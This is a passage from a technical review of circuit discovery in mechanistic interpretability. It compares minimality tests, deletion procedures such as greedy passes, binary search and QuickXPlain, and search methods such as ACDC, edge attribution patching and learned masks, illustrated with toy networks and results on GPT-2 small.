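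where s(C, x) is the circuit's score on the input x, such as the logit difference. Because they take the absolute value for each input before averaging, gains on some inputs cannot hide losses on others.

To measure the effect of removing an irrelevant edge, they add to C a random path from the network's input to its output, with at least one edge that C lacks. They assume that C does not need this path. They then remove one of the new edges at random and record the effect. They repeat this 10,000 times for each of the two largest circuits and 1,000 times for each of the others to get a range of effects for comparison.

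The null hypothesis for an edge e of the circuit is that it matters more than most of these random additions:

P( δ(e, C) > δ(e′, C′) ) > 0.9

Here C′ is the circuit with a random path added, and e′ is one of the new edges. If researchers reject this hypothesis for even one edge, the circuit contains an unnecessary edge and fails the test. Testing many edges raises the risk of a false alarm, so Shi and colleagues divide the significance level of 0.05 by the number of edges tested. In a circuit of 100 edges with 1,000 random comparisons, an edge would count as unnecessary only if its effect exceeded the random edge's effect in fewer than about 870 comparisons.

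The test therefore treats an edge as necessary unless there is evidence otherwise. If a circuit passes, researchers have found no strong evidence of unnecessary edges, but they haven't shown that every edge is needed.

Shi and colleagues applied this test and two others to six published circuits. The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the network outperform each other about equally often. The independence test checks whether the network's performance without the circuit is unrelated to its performance when intact.

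| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of x's so far (compiled) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Reversing a sequence (compiled) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction: continuing a repeated phrase | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring: next variable name in Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than: a later year to end a span | Fail | Fail | Fail |

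The first two circuits come from compiled transformers, where the correct circuit is known. The induction and docstring circuits come from small transformers with two and four layers, and the last two from GPT-2 small. The docstring result is unclear because the main text reports a pass and an appendix reports a failure, with fewer than half of the edges standing out from the random ones. The main text also says that some docstring edges can be removed without reducing faithfulness. It explains that the random edges in this small model had almost no effect, so even a tiny effect looked significant by comparison.

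Shi and colleagues then removed edges cumulatively, starting with those that had the smallest effects. The greater-than circuit lost about half its edges, and the indirect-object circuit about 20%, with little change in faithfulness. This is stronger evidence against minimality than the hypothesis test, because it produces a smaller circuit that is about as faithful, which a minimal circuit cannot contain. Even so, both circuits matched the network better than random circuits containing 90% of the network's edges, so they were far from arbitrary.

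The indirect-object circuit thus passed Wang and colleagues' test but failed Shi and colleagues' test. One reason is that Wang and colleagues removed heads while Shi and colleagues removed edges, and a necessary head can have unnecessary edges. The backup heads are probably another reason. Shi and colleagues leave the rest of the circuit in place when they remove an edge, so an edge that serves only a backup head may appear to do nothing.

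The guidelines in Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion C4 — Minimality* also do not use K. They define a minimal circuit as the smallest sufficient set of components, but they prescribe ablating components one at a time and dropping any whose removal does no harm, until no more can be dropped. This procedure establishes local minimality at most. The guidelines treat backup heads as a sign that a network has several minimal circuits, all of which researchers should report, whereas Wang and colleagues include both the backup heads and the heads they replace in a single circuit.

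Other recent work tests whether a circuit's edges are necessary as a group. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the 20 highest-ranked edges of each circuit, and faithfulness fell below 0.1 in every model. Ablating other sets of 20 edges did no comparable damage. The paper also deleted the circuit and searched the remaining graph for a backup, but found no strong one. These checks address a gap in earlier work, but they do not test minimality, because a necessary group of edges remains necessary when superfluous edges are added to it.

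### Testing every subset

Researchers can follow Niels and Iván's advice literally when a circuit is small enough. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) describes a way to train a model further so that a behaviour depends on fewer edges. The resulting circuits had between 3 and 1,976 edges. Nineteen were small enough for the researchers to run every subset of their edges, 5,952 subsets in total, and determine exactly which circuits were minimal. The minimal circuits had a median of 3 edges, and those with removable edges had a median of 6.5. In the worst case, the search had kept 12 edges when 3 were enough.

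Without the extra training, the smallest comparable circuit had 68 edges and the median had 416. Even a 68-edge circuit has far too many subsets to test, so researchers can test every subset only after changing the model through the extra training. A circuit that is minimal in the retrained model may not be minimal, or even faithful, in the original.

Testing edges one at a time can also make the edges of a large circuit look unnecessary when they are needed, which is the opposite of the error caused by cancelling pairs. In the largest docstring circuit in *Circuit Condensation*, no edge had an effect above the researchers' threshold when they removed it alone. This test would suggest that the whole circuit is superfluous, though its edges may well matter in combination.

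Three small circuits show how the kinds of test differ: the network with a backup, the network with cancelling constants, and the nine-neuron circuit with edge neurons 12, 13 and 34 from the ten-neuron example.

| Test | {A, B₁, B₂} | {A, +1, −1} | Nine-neuron circuit | Highest grade a pass can establish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove each component after some chosen K | Pass | Pass | Pass | None |
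| Remove each component alone | Fail | Pass | Pass | Locally minimal |
| Remove every subset | Fail | Fail | Pass | Minimal |

The test by Shi and colleagues belongs in the second row, but a pass only means they found no clear exception. No test in the table can show that a circuit is minimum, because none involves trying components from outside the circuit. The nine-neuron circuit therefore passes all three, although it is one neuron larger than the minimum.

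## When does deleting components one at a time yield a minimal circuit?

Deleting components one at a time always yields a minimal circuit if the faithfulness test Φ is monotone, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Without that property, the method may stop at a circuit that still contains unnecessary components. Even a monotone test does not guarantee a minimum circuit, because the deletion order determines which minimal circuit the method reaches.

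### Three deletion procedures

All three procedures begin with the whole network and a list of its n components in some chosen order.

- Binary search, which Adolfi and colleagues proposed for circuits, removes components in blocks from the front of the list. It starts with one circuit that passes Φ (the whole network) and one that fails (the empty circuit), and tests the circuit halfway between them. The halfway circuit then replaces whichever of the two had the same result. The search stops when the passing and failing circuits differ by one component.
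- A greedy pass goes through the list once. At each component, it tests the current circuit without that component and deletes the component if the circuit still passes.
- Repeated greedy passes go through the remaining components again until a whole pass deletes nothing.

| Procedure | Guarantee under any Φ | Most tests needed | With 32,000 edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | A quasi-minimal circuit | log₂ n, rounded up | 15 |
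| One greedy pass | A faithful circuit, with a quasi-minimal one along the way | n | 32,000 |
| Repeated passes | A locally minimal circuit | n(n + 1)/2 | About 512 million |

At one second per test, these counts would take 15 seconds, nine hours and 16 years. The 16-year figure is a worst case, in which every pass but the last deletes only one edge, so the passes take n, n − 1, n − 2 tests and so on down to 1. If the first pass leaves 1,000 edges and the second deletes nothing, the total is 33,000 tests.

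### Why binary search does not need monotonicity

If the first circuit in a row passes and the last one fails, then somewhere in the row a passing circuit comes directly before a failing one. Binary search finds such a pair because it always keeps a passing circuit at the start of its search range and a failing circuit at the end. The two circuits in the pair differ by one component, which is a breaking point of the passing circuit. This holds whatever the results are elsewhere in the row.

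The six-node exclusive-or network, which outputs x₂, illustrates this. Removing the nodes in the order v₆, v₅, v₄, v₃, v₂, v₁ gives this row:

| Nodes removed | Nodes left | Output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | v₁ to v₆ | x₂ | Pass |
| 1 | v₁ to v₅ | x₂ | Pass |
| 2 | v₁ to v₄ | x₁ | Fail |
| 3 | v₁, v₂, v₃ | x₂ | Pass |
| 4 | v₁, v₂ | x₁ ⊕ x₂ | Fail |
| 5 | v₁ | x₂ | Pass |
| 6 | None | 0 | Fail |

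The results alternate, so the test is not monotone. A pass comes directly before a fail in three places. Binary search first tests the circuit with three nodes removed, which passes, then the one with four removed, which fails. It returns {v₁, v₂, v₃} with v₃ as the breaking point. If the list runs from v₁ to v₆ instead, both tests fail and the search returns the whole network, with v₁ as the breaking point.

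A greedy pass from v₆ to v₁ deletes only v₆, because removing any one of the other five nodes then breaks the circuit. It uses six tests to reach a circuit of five nodes, while binary search used two tests to reach a circuit of three. So a stronger guarantee need not mean a smaller circuit when the test is not monotone. However, in experiments by Hadad and colleagues on a small network that classifies handwritten digits, binary search stopped at larger circuits than the greedy pass did.

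Adolfi and colleagues don't specify the order of the list, but suggest that researchers could use gradients to choose it. A good order puts the least useful components first, so that the search can discard a large block of them at once. Binary search requires the empty circuit to fail, which researchers should check. Hadad and colleagues excluded from their results one case in which even the empty circuit passed.

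### Why one greedy pass may not be enough

A greedy pass keeps a component if removing it at that moment would break the circuit, but later deletions can make that component unnecessary. Suppose three components a, b and c each output 1, and the network outputs 1 if a + b − c is above 0 and 0 otherwise. The whole network outputs 1 because 1 + 1 − 1 = 1.

A greedy pass in the order a, b, c keeps a and b, because deleting either from the whole network would leave an output of 0. It then deletes c, because a + b = 2. The result is {a, b}, from which either component could now be deleted. This circuit is not even quasi-minimal, although the pass began with a quasi-minimal circuit, the whole network. For this reason Hadad and colleagues claim only that a greedy pass visits a quasi-minimal circuit, not that it returns one.

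A second pass deletes a, and a third confirms that b has to stay. The three passes take 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 tests, the most possible for three components. If c had come first in the list, a single pass would have reached {b}.

Repeated passes end only after testing every remaining component against the final circuit, so the result is locally minimal. Software engineers get the same guarantee from delta debugging, a method for shrinking a program's input while preserving the failure it triggers. According to *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing*, the method's main algorithm guarantees "1-minimality", another term for local minimality, but in the worst case the number of tests it needs grows with the square of the input's size.

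### The proof for monotone tests

If the test is monotone, one greedy pass yields a minimal circuit. Hadad and colleagues prove this by contradiction, supposing that the circuit C that the pass returns contains a smaller faithful circuit, C′.

1. Choose a component c that is in C but not in C′.
2. When the pass reached c, the current circuit, D, contained all of C, because the pass only ever deletes components.
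3. The pass kept c, so D \ {c} failed the test.
4. But D \ {c} contains all of C′, which is faithful. By monotonicity, D \ {c} must pass.

Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other, so C′ cannot exist and C is minimal.

If the test is monotone, a similar argument proves that every locally minimal circuit is minimal. Suppose that C is locally minimal but that C \ S is faithful for some non-empty set S of its components. For any component i in S, C \ {i} contains C \ S, so it is also faithful, which contradicts local minimality. Checking whether a circuit of 26 attention heads is minimal then takes 26 tests instead of 67 million.

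The proof also gives researchers a way to detect some non-monotone tests with little extra compute. Under a monotone test, a second greedy pass can never delete anything. If a second pass does delete a component, as in the example with a, b and c, the test is not monotone. A second pass that deletes nothing does not prove that the test is monotone. For example, it would delete nothing from the exclusive-or network, whose test is not monotone.

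Monotonicity also lets a researcher use faster methods. *The Sets of Power* (2024) describes the general problem of finding a minimal set with a monotone property and lists deletion as one of several known algorithms. Another is QuickXPlain, which Ulrich Junker published in 2004. *Understanding the QuickXPlain Algorithm* (Rodler, 2020) proves that it works for any monotone property.

QuickXPlain splits the components into two halves and tests the first half alone. If the first half passes, the algorithm discards the whole second half after that one test. If it fails, the algorithm keeps the first half fixed and splits the second half again to find the components needed to pass. It then keeps those components fixed and searches the first half in the same way.

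Every group that the algorithm splits contains at least one component of the final circuit, and each split leads to at most two tests. With 32,000 edges, it takes at most 15 successive splits to get down to a single edge. A final circuit of 100 edges therefore takes at most 2 × 100 × 15 = 3,000 tests, compared to 32,000 for a greedy pass.

### How monotonicity fails

A network's weights can make its test monotone. In the ten-neuron example, all the weights are positive and ablated neurons output 0, so adding a neuron can only raise the sum that reaches the output. Trained networks also have negative weights, which let components cancel or suppress one another.

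Hadad and colleagues describe a network that computes max(0, x) − max(0, x) + x, where the first two terms cancel. The last term alone is a faithful circuit, but adding just one of the cancelling terms makes it unfaithful. All three procedures can return the entire network, no matter how many such pairs it has.

Suppression has a similar effect. In the network with a + b − c, the circuit {a} passes, {a, c} fails because c suppresses a, and {a, b, c} passes again because b offsets c.

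In GPT-2 small, a larger indirect-object circuit can fail where a smaller one passes. With a tolerance of 0.4, the whole network and the naive 13-head circuit of Wang and colleagues both pass, but their full 26-head circuit, which also includes the negative name movers, fails. Greedy deletion need not stop at the 13-head circuit, and may never reach it if the circuits in between fail.

Delta debugging faces the same problem. *Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment* (2025) lists monotonicity among the method's core assumptions, but notes that syntax errors and other mistakes can make some results inconsistent. A pair of brackets, for example, can only be deleted together, like a pair of cancelling neurons. Deleting only the opening bracket may produce a program that doesn't run, while deleting both leaves the original failure intact.

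### A test designed to be monotone

Hadad and colleagues propose a condition under which a test is monotone. It combines two kinds of faithfulness that cover continuous regions instead of samples:

- A circuit is input-robust if it stays within a tolerance δ of the network for every input in a region Z, with the components outside the circuit fixed at constant values.
- A circuit is patching-robust if it stays within δ on chosen inputs, whichever input from a region Z′ supplies the activations of the components outside the circuit.

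The combined test requires both at once. For every z in Z and every z′ in Z′,

| f_C(z, with outside activations from z′) − f_G(z) | ≤ δ

The researchers join the network and the circuit into one larger network so that their proof software can check all these cases. Checking every case is a much stricter standard than sampling. On the digit classifier, a greedy pass that used sampled inputs found circuits averaging 12.6 neurons, but only 19.2% of those circuits were input-robust. When the pass had to prove input-robustness at each step, all the circuits were input-robust, and the average size rose to 15.8 neurons.

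The combined test is monotone if two further conditions hold. Z′ must contain Z, and the activations that inputs in Z′ produce must be closed under concatenation. That is, if we take the activations of some components from one input in Z′ and those of other components from another, some single input in Z′ must produce the whole combination.

Suppose C passes, and add a component c to it. The larger circuit runs on z with the components outside it patched from z′, while c has its normal activation on z. This is the same as running C on z with c patched from z and the other outside components patched from z′. Since Z′ contains z and the activations are closed under concatenation, a single input in Z′ produces this combination of patches, so the test of C already covered this case. Adding a component therefore only removes cases from the test, and the largest error cannot grow.

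The cancelling network shows why closure matters. Let both Z and Z′ be the inputs from 0 to 1, and require an exact match. A circuit containing only the last term outputs z, because both cancelling terms take their values from z′ and still cancel. Adding the first cancelling term changes the output to z − z′ + z, which is 2 instead of 1 when z = 1 and z′ = 0, so the larger circuit fails. Closure does not hold because no single input makes one cancelling term 1 and the other 0.

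We could restore monotonicity in this example by patching each outside component from a separate input. The circuit with only the last term would then fail too, because the two cancelling terms could take values from different inputs and no longer cancel. Only the whole network would pass. However, the test would count the cancelling pair as necessary because of combinations of values that never occur in the intact network.

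### Could a transformer meet the condition?

Researchers could meet the condition that Z′ contains Z for a transformer, because they choose both regions. With text, they could use a finite set of prompts instead of a continuous region. For 100 prompts, each test would involve 10,000 pairs of z and z′, which they could run directly. Continuous regions are harder to check. Hadad and colleagues describe transformers as a major challenge for current verification software, and the networks in their experiments had at most 72 components.

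Closure is the more serious obstacle, and better software would not remove it. Suppose the activation of a component d depends only on earlier components. For any two inputs z and z′ in Z′, closure requires a single input that gives the earlier components their activations on z and gives d its activation on z′. But any input that gives the earlier components their activations on z also gives d its activation on z. So d must have the same activation on z and z′, which means it is constant on Z′.

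Taken literally, closure therefore fails in any network where a component in a later layer depends on earlier components and varies with the input. Transformers have many such components, since later attention heads and MLPs read the outputs of earlier ones. Even two heads in the same layer may vary together. If two name mover heads read the same signal, closure would require a prompt on which one copies "Mary" while the other copies "John".

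The proof also makes the simplifying assumption that each component inside the circuit has the same activation as in the intact network on z. When researchers run a circuit, however, a component that receives patched inputs computes a new activation from them, possibly one that the intact network never produces. A weaker form of closure would therefore need a new proof.

The digit classifier has the same problem, because it has two hidden layers and an output layer. Hadad and colleagues ran the combined test on it with Z′ slightly larger than Z but did not check closure. The claim that a greedy pass makes the circuits minimal depends on closure, although the software's proofs that they are faithful do not.

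The size of Z′ also affects how to interpret a small circuit. In a separate experiment on patching-robustness, the patches came from images almost identical to the original, so the components outside the circuit still carried much of their usual information. The circuits averaged 11.3 of the network's 34 neurons when each pixel could change by up to 0.005, and 23.2 when it could change by up to 0.05.

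### Why the order of deletion matters

Even when a test is monotone, different deletion orders can lead to minimal circuits of different sizes. In the ten-neuron example, the triangle circuit has eight neurons and the other three minimal circuits have nine. The whole network can lose only one of its four active edge neurons and still pass the test.

Removing vertex neuron 1, 2 or 3 from the whole network would switch off at least two edge neurons, so a greedy pass always keeps these three. The outcome depends on which of the other five neurons comes first in the list. If it is vertex neuron 4 or edge neuron 34, the pass keeps the triangle and reaches the minimum. If it is edge neuron 12, 13 or 23, the pass ends with nine neurons. A random order therefore reaches the minimum with probability 2/5.

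In their experiments, Hadad and colleagues work from the later layers to the earlier ones, in a fixed order within each layer. In the ten-neuron example, this order deletes edge neuron 12 first and ends with nine neurons. Working from the earlier layers to the later ones deletes vertex neuron 4 first and always reaches the minimum. Neither direction is better in general, but a researcher who uses only one fixed order would miss the other result.

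Under a monotone test, at least one order leads to a minimum circuit. If all the components outside a minimum circuit come first in the list, the pass deletes them all, because what remains always contains that circuit. It then keeps all of the circuit's components. But a researcher would already have to know a minimum circuit to write down such an order.

One remedy is to repeat the greedy pass in random orders and keep the smallest result. In the ten-neuron example, five runs find the minimum with probability 1 − (3/5)⁵, or about 92%. This method works much less well when a network contains many independent choices.

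Suppose a network has ten separate modules, each computing a OR (b₁ AND b₂), and every module must output 1. The minimum circuit keeps only a in each module, so it has ten components. The outcome in each module depends on which of its three components comes first in the list. If a comes first, the pass deletes it and then has to keep both b₁ and b₂. If b₁ or b₂ comes first, the pass deletes both of them and keeps a. When the list is in random order, each module keeps one component with probability 2/3 and two with probability 1/3.

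A pass reaches the minimum only if it reduces each of the ten modules to its smallest circuit, which has probability (2/3)¹⁰, or about 1.7%. The expected size of the resulting circuit is 10 × 4/3, or about 13.3 components. Only one of the network's 1,024 minimal circuits is minimum. A researcher would need to try 40 random orders for an even chance of finding it, and 172 for a 95% chance. In a graph of 32,000 edges, 172 greedy passes would take about 5.5 million tests.

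With 100 modules, the probability that a single run finds the minimum falls to about 2.5 in 10¹⁸, although the expected size is still only a third above the minimum. Random restarts can therefore find a reasonably small circuit, but they have almost no chance of finding the smallest. A researcher also can't tell from the results how close the best run came to the minimum, because finding a circuit of a certain size doesn't rule out a smaller one.

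## What do the search methods used on language models return?

The search methods used on language models usually return small circuits, but none guarantees that a circuit is minimal or even faithful, so researchers have to run the circuit to check that it is faithful. The methods differ mainly in how often they run the circuit while building it. A forward pass runs the network on a set of prompts. A backward pass then computes gradients, which show how the output would respond to a small change in each activation.

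| Method | How it chooses edges | Cost | When it runs the circuit itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Deletes an edge if the extra damage is below a threshold | One forward pass per edge | At every deletion |
| Edge attribution patching | Estimates each edge's effect from a gradient and keeps the top k | Two forward passes and one backward pass | Only after choosing |
| The same with integrated gradients | Averages the gradient over several blended inputs | About five forward and five backward passes | Only after choosing |
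| Learned masks | Adjusts a mask in many small steps to balance accuracy and size | One forward and one backward pass per step | Throughout, but with some edges only partly ablated |

### ACDC: deleting edges one at a time

Early researchers found circuits by hand, patching one part of a model after another. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated this step with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery). It starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output. At each node, it tries to remove every incoming edge in turn, patching the edge with its activation on a corrupted prompt, one that resembles the original but does not produce the behaviour. If H is the current circuit and H′ is H without the edge, ACDC deletes the edge when

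D_KL(G ‖ H′) − D_KL(G ‖ H) < τ

ACDC resembles a greedy pass but uses a different test for deleting an edge. A greedy pass deletes an edge if the trial circuit stays close enough to the whole network. ACDC deletes it if the trial circuit's divergence exceeds the current circuit's by less than τ, so small losses can add up. Suppose that removing each of 100 edges adds 0.01 to the divergence, and that τ is 0.05. ACDC deletes all 100 and ends with a divergence of 1, while a greedy pass with a tolerance of 0.05 would delete five and keep the other 95. ACDC's rule guarantees only that the final divergence is no more than τ times the number of deleted edges.

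Losses added up in Conmy and colleagues' experiments on the docstring task, where a small model with 1,377 edges completes Python documentation. With the threshold τ at 0.005, ACDC kept 258 edges and the divergence was 0.33, or 66 times the threshold. With τ at 0.095, it kept 34 edges and the divergence was 1.2. On average, the 34-edge circuit gave a wrong variable name a logit 1.7 higher than the right one, whereas the full model gave the right name a logit 0.48 higher. Researchers can use the threshold to control how aggressively ACDC prunes, but not to predict how faithful the resulting circuit will be.

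The best-known result concerns the greater-than task, where GPT-2 small completes a span of years. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and all 68 were in a circuit that other researchers had found by hand. Conmy and colleagues count 262 edges in that earlier circuit. For this run they replaced KL divergence with the difference in probability between valid and invalid years, and set τ to 0.01585. (Their general rule for measures other than KL divergence has its two terms in the wrong order. As printed, it would delete an edge no matter how much damage that did.)

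The agreement with the earlier circuit is good evidence that ACDC found real parts of the mechanism. But it does not show that all 68 edges are necessary or that the other 194 are superfluous, because it does not test what happens when edges are removed.

ACDC needs one forward pass per edge. A graph with n nodes has at most n(n − 1)/2 edges, so the number of passes grows at most quadratically with the number of nodes, not exponentially as Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) claim in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on the indirect-object task in eight minutes, using a coarse graph and one A100 graphics processor. Some runs on finer graphs took several hours.

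The order of deletion affects ACDC, as it does any greedy pass. On the induction task, where a model continues a repeated phrase, Conmy and colleagues got better results by testing the heads within each layer in increasing order of their index. *MechRL* replaces the fixed order with a policy that learns which edges to remove, with faithfulness as its reward. One policy, trained on twelve behaviours of GPT-2 small, also found a faithful circuit for a behaviour it was not trained on. However, the method filters the graph before the policy starts, so the policy cannot find circuits that include edges removed by the filter.

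### Does ACDC find quasi-minimal circuits?

Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC runs too fast to solve the problems they prove hard, including finding a minimal circuit. They think ACDC often gives interesting results because it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits.

ACDC's speed is weaker evidence than it seems that the method can miss minimal circuits, because the hardness result for minimal circuits applies only when there is a size limit, and ACDC has none. A greedy pass is just as fast and finds a minimal circuit when the test is monotone. ACDC can miss minimal circuits because edges may cancel one another and because it judges each deletion against a different circuit.

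The claim about quasi-minimal circuits is nearly right. Suppose a researcher fixes a tolerance T for the divergence from the whole network. Whenever ACDC's current circuit is within T but removing the edge being tested would push the divergence above T, the current circuit is quasi-minimal and that edge is its breaking point. ACDC already computes the divergence with and without the edge, so the researcher could record such a circuit without extra computation.

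But ACDC then keeps deleting, and the circuit it returns may not be quasi-minimal. The previous section described a network that outputs 1 if a + b − c is above 0. Suppose a, b and c are inputs, so the graph has only three edges, and the divergence is 0 for the right output and 1 for the wrong one. With τ at 0.5 and zero ablation, ACDC returns {a, b}, as a single greedy pass does, and this circuit has no breaking point. In the example with 100 small losses, ACDC returns an empty circuit, which is not faithful.

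ACDC may pass through a quasi-minimal circuit without returning one, so its thousands of tests give no stronger guarantee than the 15 or so tests of a binary search. They may well lead to a smaller circuit, however.

### Ranking edges by their gradients

To avoid testing every edge, Syed and colleagues estimate all the effects at once with a method called edge attribution patching, or EAP. For each edge, they compute

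estimated effect = (corrupted activation − normal activation) × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the output measure changes as the edge's activation begins to move away from its normal value. EAP estimates the edge's effect by assuming that this rate stays constant up to the corrupted value. It then ranks the edges by the absolute size of their estimated effects and keeps the top k.

EAP's estimates are rough. On the docstring task, they accounted for only 27% of the variation in the effects measured by patching. Even so, EAP matched published circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks.

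A circuit can contain most of the nodes in a published circuit and still be unfaithful. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024), the smallest edge attribution patching (EAP) circuit that contained at least 90% of the nodes in the published indirect-object circuit had a faithfulness of 0%. On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they reached 1,000 edges, partly because EAP gave a low score to an edge the model needs for this task, the one from the input to the first MLP.

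Hanna and colleagues improved the estimates by averaging the gradient over inputs that blend the corrupted prompt with the original. They call this EAP-IG, after integrated gradients, an older method for measuring the importance of inputs. Five blends are enough in practice. A network with a simple backup shows why the change helps. Conmy and colleagues describe an output neuron that computes

1 − max(0, 1 − x − y)

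Let x and y both copy an input that is 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The output is 1 if either x or y is present, so each is a backup for the other.

| How the edge is scored | Score for x | Score for y |
|---|---|---|
| Patching one edge at a time | 0 | 0 |
| EAP | 0 | 0 |
| EAP-IG with five blends | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Patching x alone changes nothing, because y keeps the output at 1. The gradient is also zero, because 1 − x − y is −1 and a small change leaves it below 0. Both edges therefore rank at the bottom, and the circuit fails if both are removed. EAP-IG also measures the gradient when x and y are both 0.2 and when they are both 0.4. The output responds to changes at those two points, so two of its five gradients are 1 and the average is 0.4.

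But EAP-IG gives the two edges the same score. If the cut-off keeps both, neither is a breaking point. ACDC deletes whichever edge it tests first and then has to keep the other, which gives a minimal circuit. Conmy and colleagues list this as a limitation because they wanted to find both inputs, a reasonable complaint if the aim is completeness but not if it is minimality.

### Where to cut the ranking

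Hanna and colleagues start at the output and repeatedly add the highest-scoring edge among those that lead into the circuit so far, instead of simply keeping the top k edges. They call this procedure greedy, but the guarantees for greedy deletion do not apply because it adds edges instead of deleting them and does not run the circuit while choosing. They rank edges by absolute score, so the circuit also includes strong edges that push against the right answer.

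Researchers then build circuits of several sizes and take the smallest one that reaches a target. Hanna and colleagues aimed for 85% of the model's performance with 1–2% of its edges. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* also uses EAP-IG with a target of 85%, on four models with up to about four billion parameters. *GKnow* (2026), which studies how models represent gender, sets a target of 80%. It tests circuits of 10,000 edges, 20,000 edges and so on in models with seven and eight billion parameters.

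These models have more than a million edges, so researchers rank edges instead of testing each one. At one second per edge, ACDC would take at least 12 days. However, steps of 10,000 edges are coarse. If the circuit with 20,000 edges passes and the one with 10,000 fails, a circuit with 10,001 might pass too. A binary search between the two sizes would find a quasi-minimal circuit in fourteen more tests. Without those tests, the researcher doesn't know of any breaking point.

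Fixing a circuit's size without a faithfulness target is riskier. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used EAP to find circuits with 5% of GPT-2's edges for seven variants of the indirect-object prompts. When each circuit was tested on the variant it came from, the faithfulness scores ranged from −0.85 to 0.40. None of the circuits would pass a reasonable faithfulness test, so it makes no sense to ask whether they are minimal.

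### Learned masks

Masks turn the search into a training problem. Each component gets a number between 0 and 1, which blends its normal activation with the substitute value. The model's own weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts the mask to minimise

loss + λ × size

The loss measures how far the circuit's output is from the target, and λ sets how much the loss can rise for each additional component removed. At the end, every number in the mask becomes 0 or 1.

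If training always found the mask with the lowest total of loss and size penalty, the result would be a minimum circuit for a tolerance equal to its own loss, because any smaller circuit with the same or a lower loss would have a lower total. This guarantee would be stronger than any that a ranking or a greedy pass provides, but gradient descent may not find that mask, and rounding the mask values can change the loss.

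Even perfect training would miss some minimum circuits. Suppose the only available circuits have 2, 6 and 10 edges, with losses of 1.0, 0.6 and 0. The six-edge circuit's total, its loss plus λ for each edge, is 0.6 + 6λ. This is lower than the two-edge circuit's total only if λ is below 0.1, and lower than the ten-edge circuit's only if λ is above 0.15. No value of λ satisfies both conditions, so a researcher who tolerates a loss of up to 0.6 would end up with ten edges, although six are enough.

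Researchers have applied masks at several levels of detail. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) puts them on edges and scales to CodeLlama-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters, using 32 H100 graphics processors. The circuits it finds in large models can still have hundreds of edges. The paper suggests running EAP first to save time. Syed and colleagues also ran EAP first, and found that running ACDC on the remaining edges improved the match with the published docstring circuit. In both cases, the second search can only find circuits within the edges EAP kept. If EAP discards both x and y in the backup example, the second search cannot recover them.

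*Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024) presents DiscoGP, which can mask individual weights as well as edges. The paper reports three comparisons between masking edges alone and masking both.

| Comparison | Edges only: edges kept, KL divergence | Edges and weights: edges kept, KL divergence | Weights kept in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.87%, 0.0757 | 2.98%, 0.0569 | 3.08% |
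| Second | 2.97%, 0.0322 | 2.03%, 0.0204 | 1.79% |
| Third | 3.15%, 0.0046 | 2.09%, 0.0026 | 3.25% |

Removing about 97% of the weights as well brought the circuit closer to the full model in every case, and in two cases it also left fewer edges. Either the deleted weights were interfering with the circuit, or the search over edges alone had not found the best result, but the figures do not show which. They also do not prove that the edge-only circuits are larger than the minimum, because the smaller sets of edges might fail if their weights were restored.

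*Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) masks nodes instead. Its loss adds a penalty when the right answer does not score higher than a wrong one by a set margin, so training favors masks that preserve correct answers as well as match the original model.

Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), in *Circuit Compositions*, mask single neurons and push the mask's values toward 0 or 1 during training, before the final rounding. They tested the method on transformers compiled from four simple programs, where the correct circuit is known, and recovered every neuron. A learned mask can therefore find an exact answer, although a compiled network is an easier case than a trained one because it has one intended mechanism. They define the minimal circuit as the smallest in a set of candidates. If the candidates are only the masks that training produced, this definition does not rule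 out a smaller circuit elsewhere in the network.

### Optimal ablation as a search method

Li and Janson, who search for the least harmful constant to replace each ablated activation, also developed a circuit search method called uniform gradient sampling. They warn that the values in an ordinary mask may get stuck between 0 and 1, which turns edges down instead of removing them. Their method instead gives each edge a probability of being kept and samples many circuits from these probabilities.

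Updating the probability of one edge requires knowing how much the loss changes when the edge goes from fully present to fully ablated. The method mixes the edge's normal and substitute values in a random proportion between 0 and 1, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to that proportion, and averages over many samples. The average slope over an interval of length 1 equals the total change across it, so on average this gives the exact effect of removing the edge from the sampled circuit.

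Unlike EAP-IG, this method measures each edge while other edges are missing. In the backup example, x has an effect only in samples without y. If the probability of keeping y falls, the measured effect of x rises, which makes x more likely to stay and y even less likely. Training can therefore settle on one of the two edges, as ACDC does, instead of giving both the same score.

The circuits may also be smaller because the ablation does less damage. A circuit that passes when the missing activations are set to their means must also pass, on the same loss and tolerance, when they are set to the best constants for that circuit, because the means are among the constants to choose from. The minimum circuit under optimal ablation is therefore never larger than the one under mean ablation. A difference in size between circuits found with the two ablations reflects the choice of ablation as well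 as the search method.

### Comparing methods by size and faithfulness

Since most methods can produce circuits of any size, researchers compare them by plotting faithfulness against size. The better method reaches high faithfulness with fewer edges. Conmy and colleagues drew such a plot for the induction task on a model with 305 edges. For circuits with more than 20 edges, ACDC did slightly better than a learned mask and a gradient-based ranking.

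*MIB* (2025) made this kind of comparison standard with the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which has public leaderboards and a private test set. It reduces the curve to two numbers, which *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) also uses. If k is the share of the network's edges in a circuit and f is its faithfulness, with 1 for the full model's performance, they are:

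- CPR, the area under the curve of f as k goes from 0 to 1. Higher is better.
- CMD, the area between that curve and 1. Lower is better.

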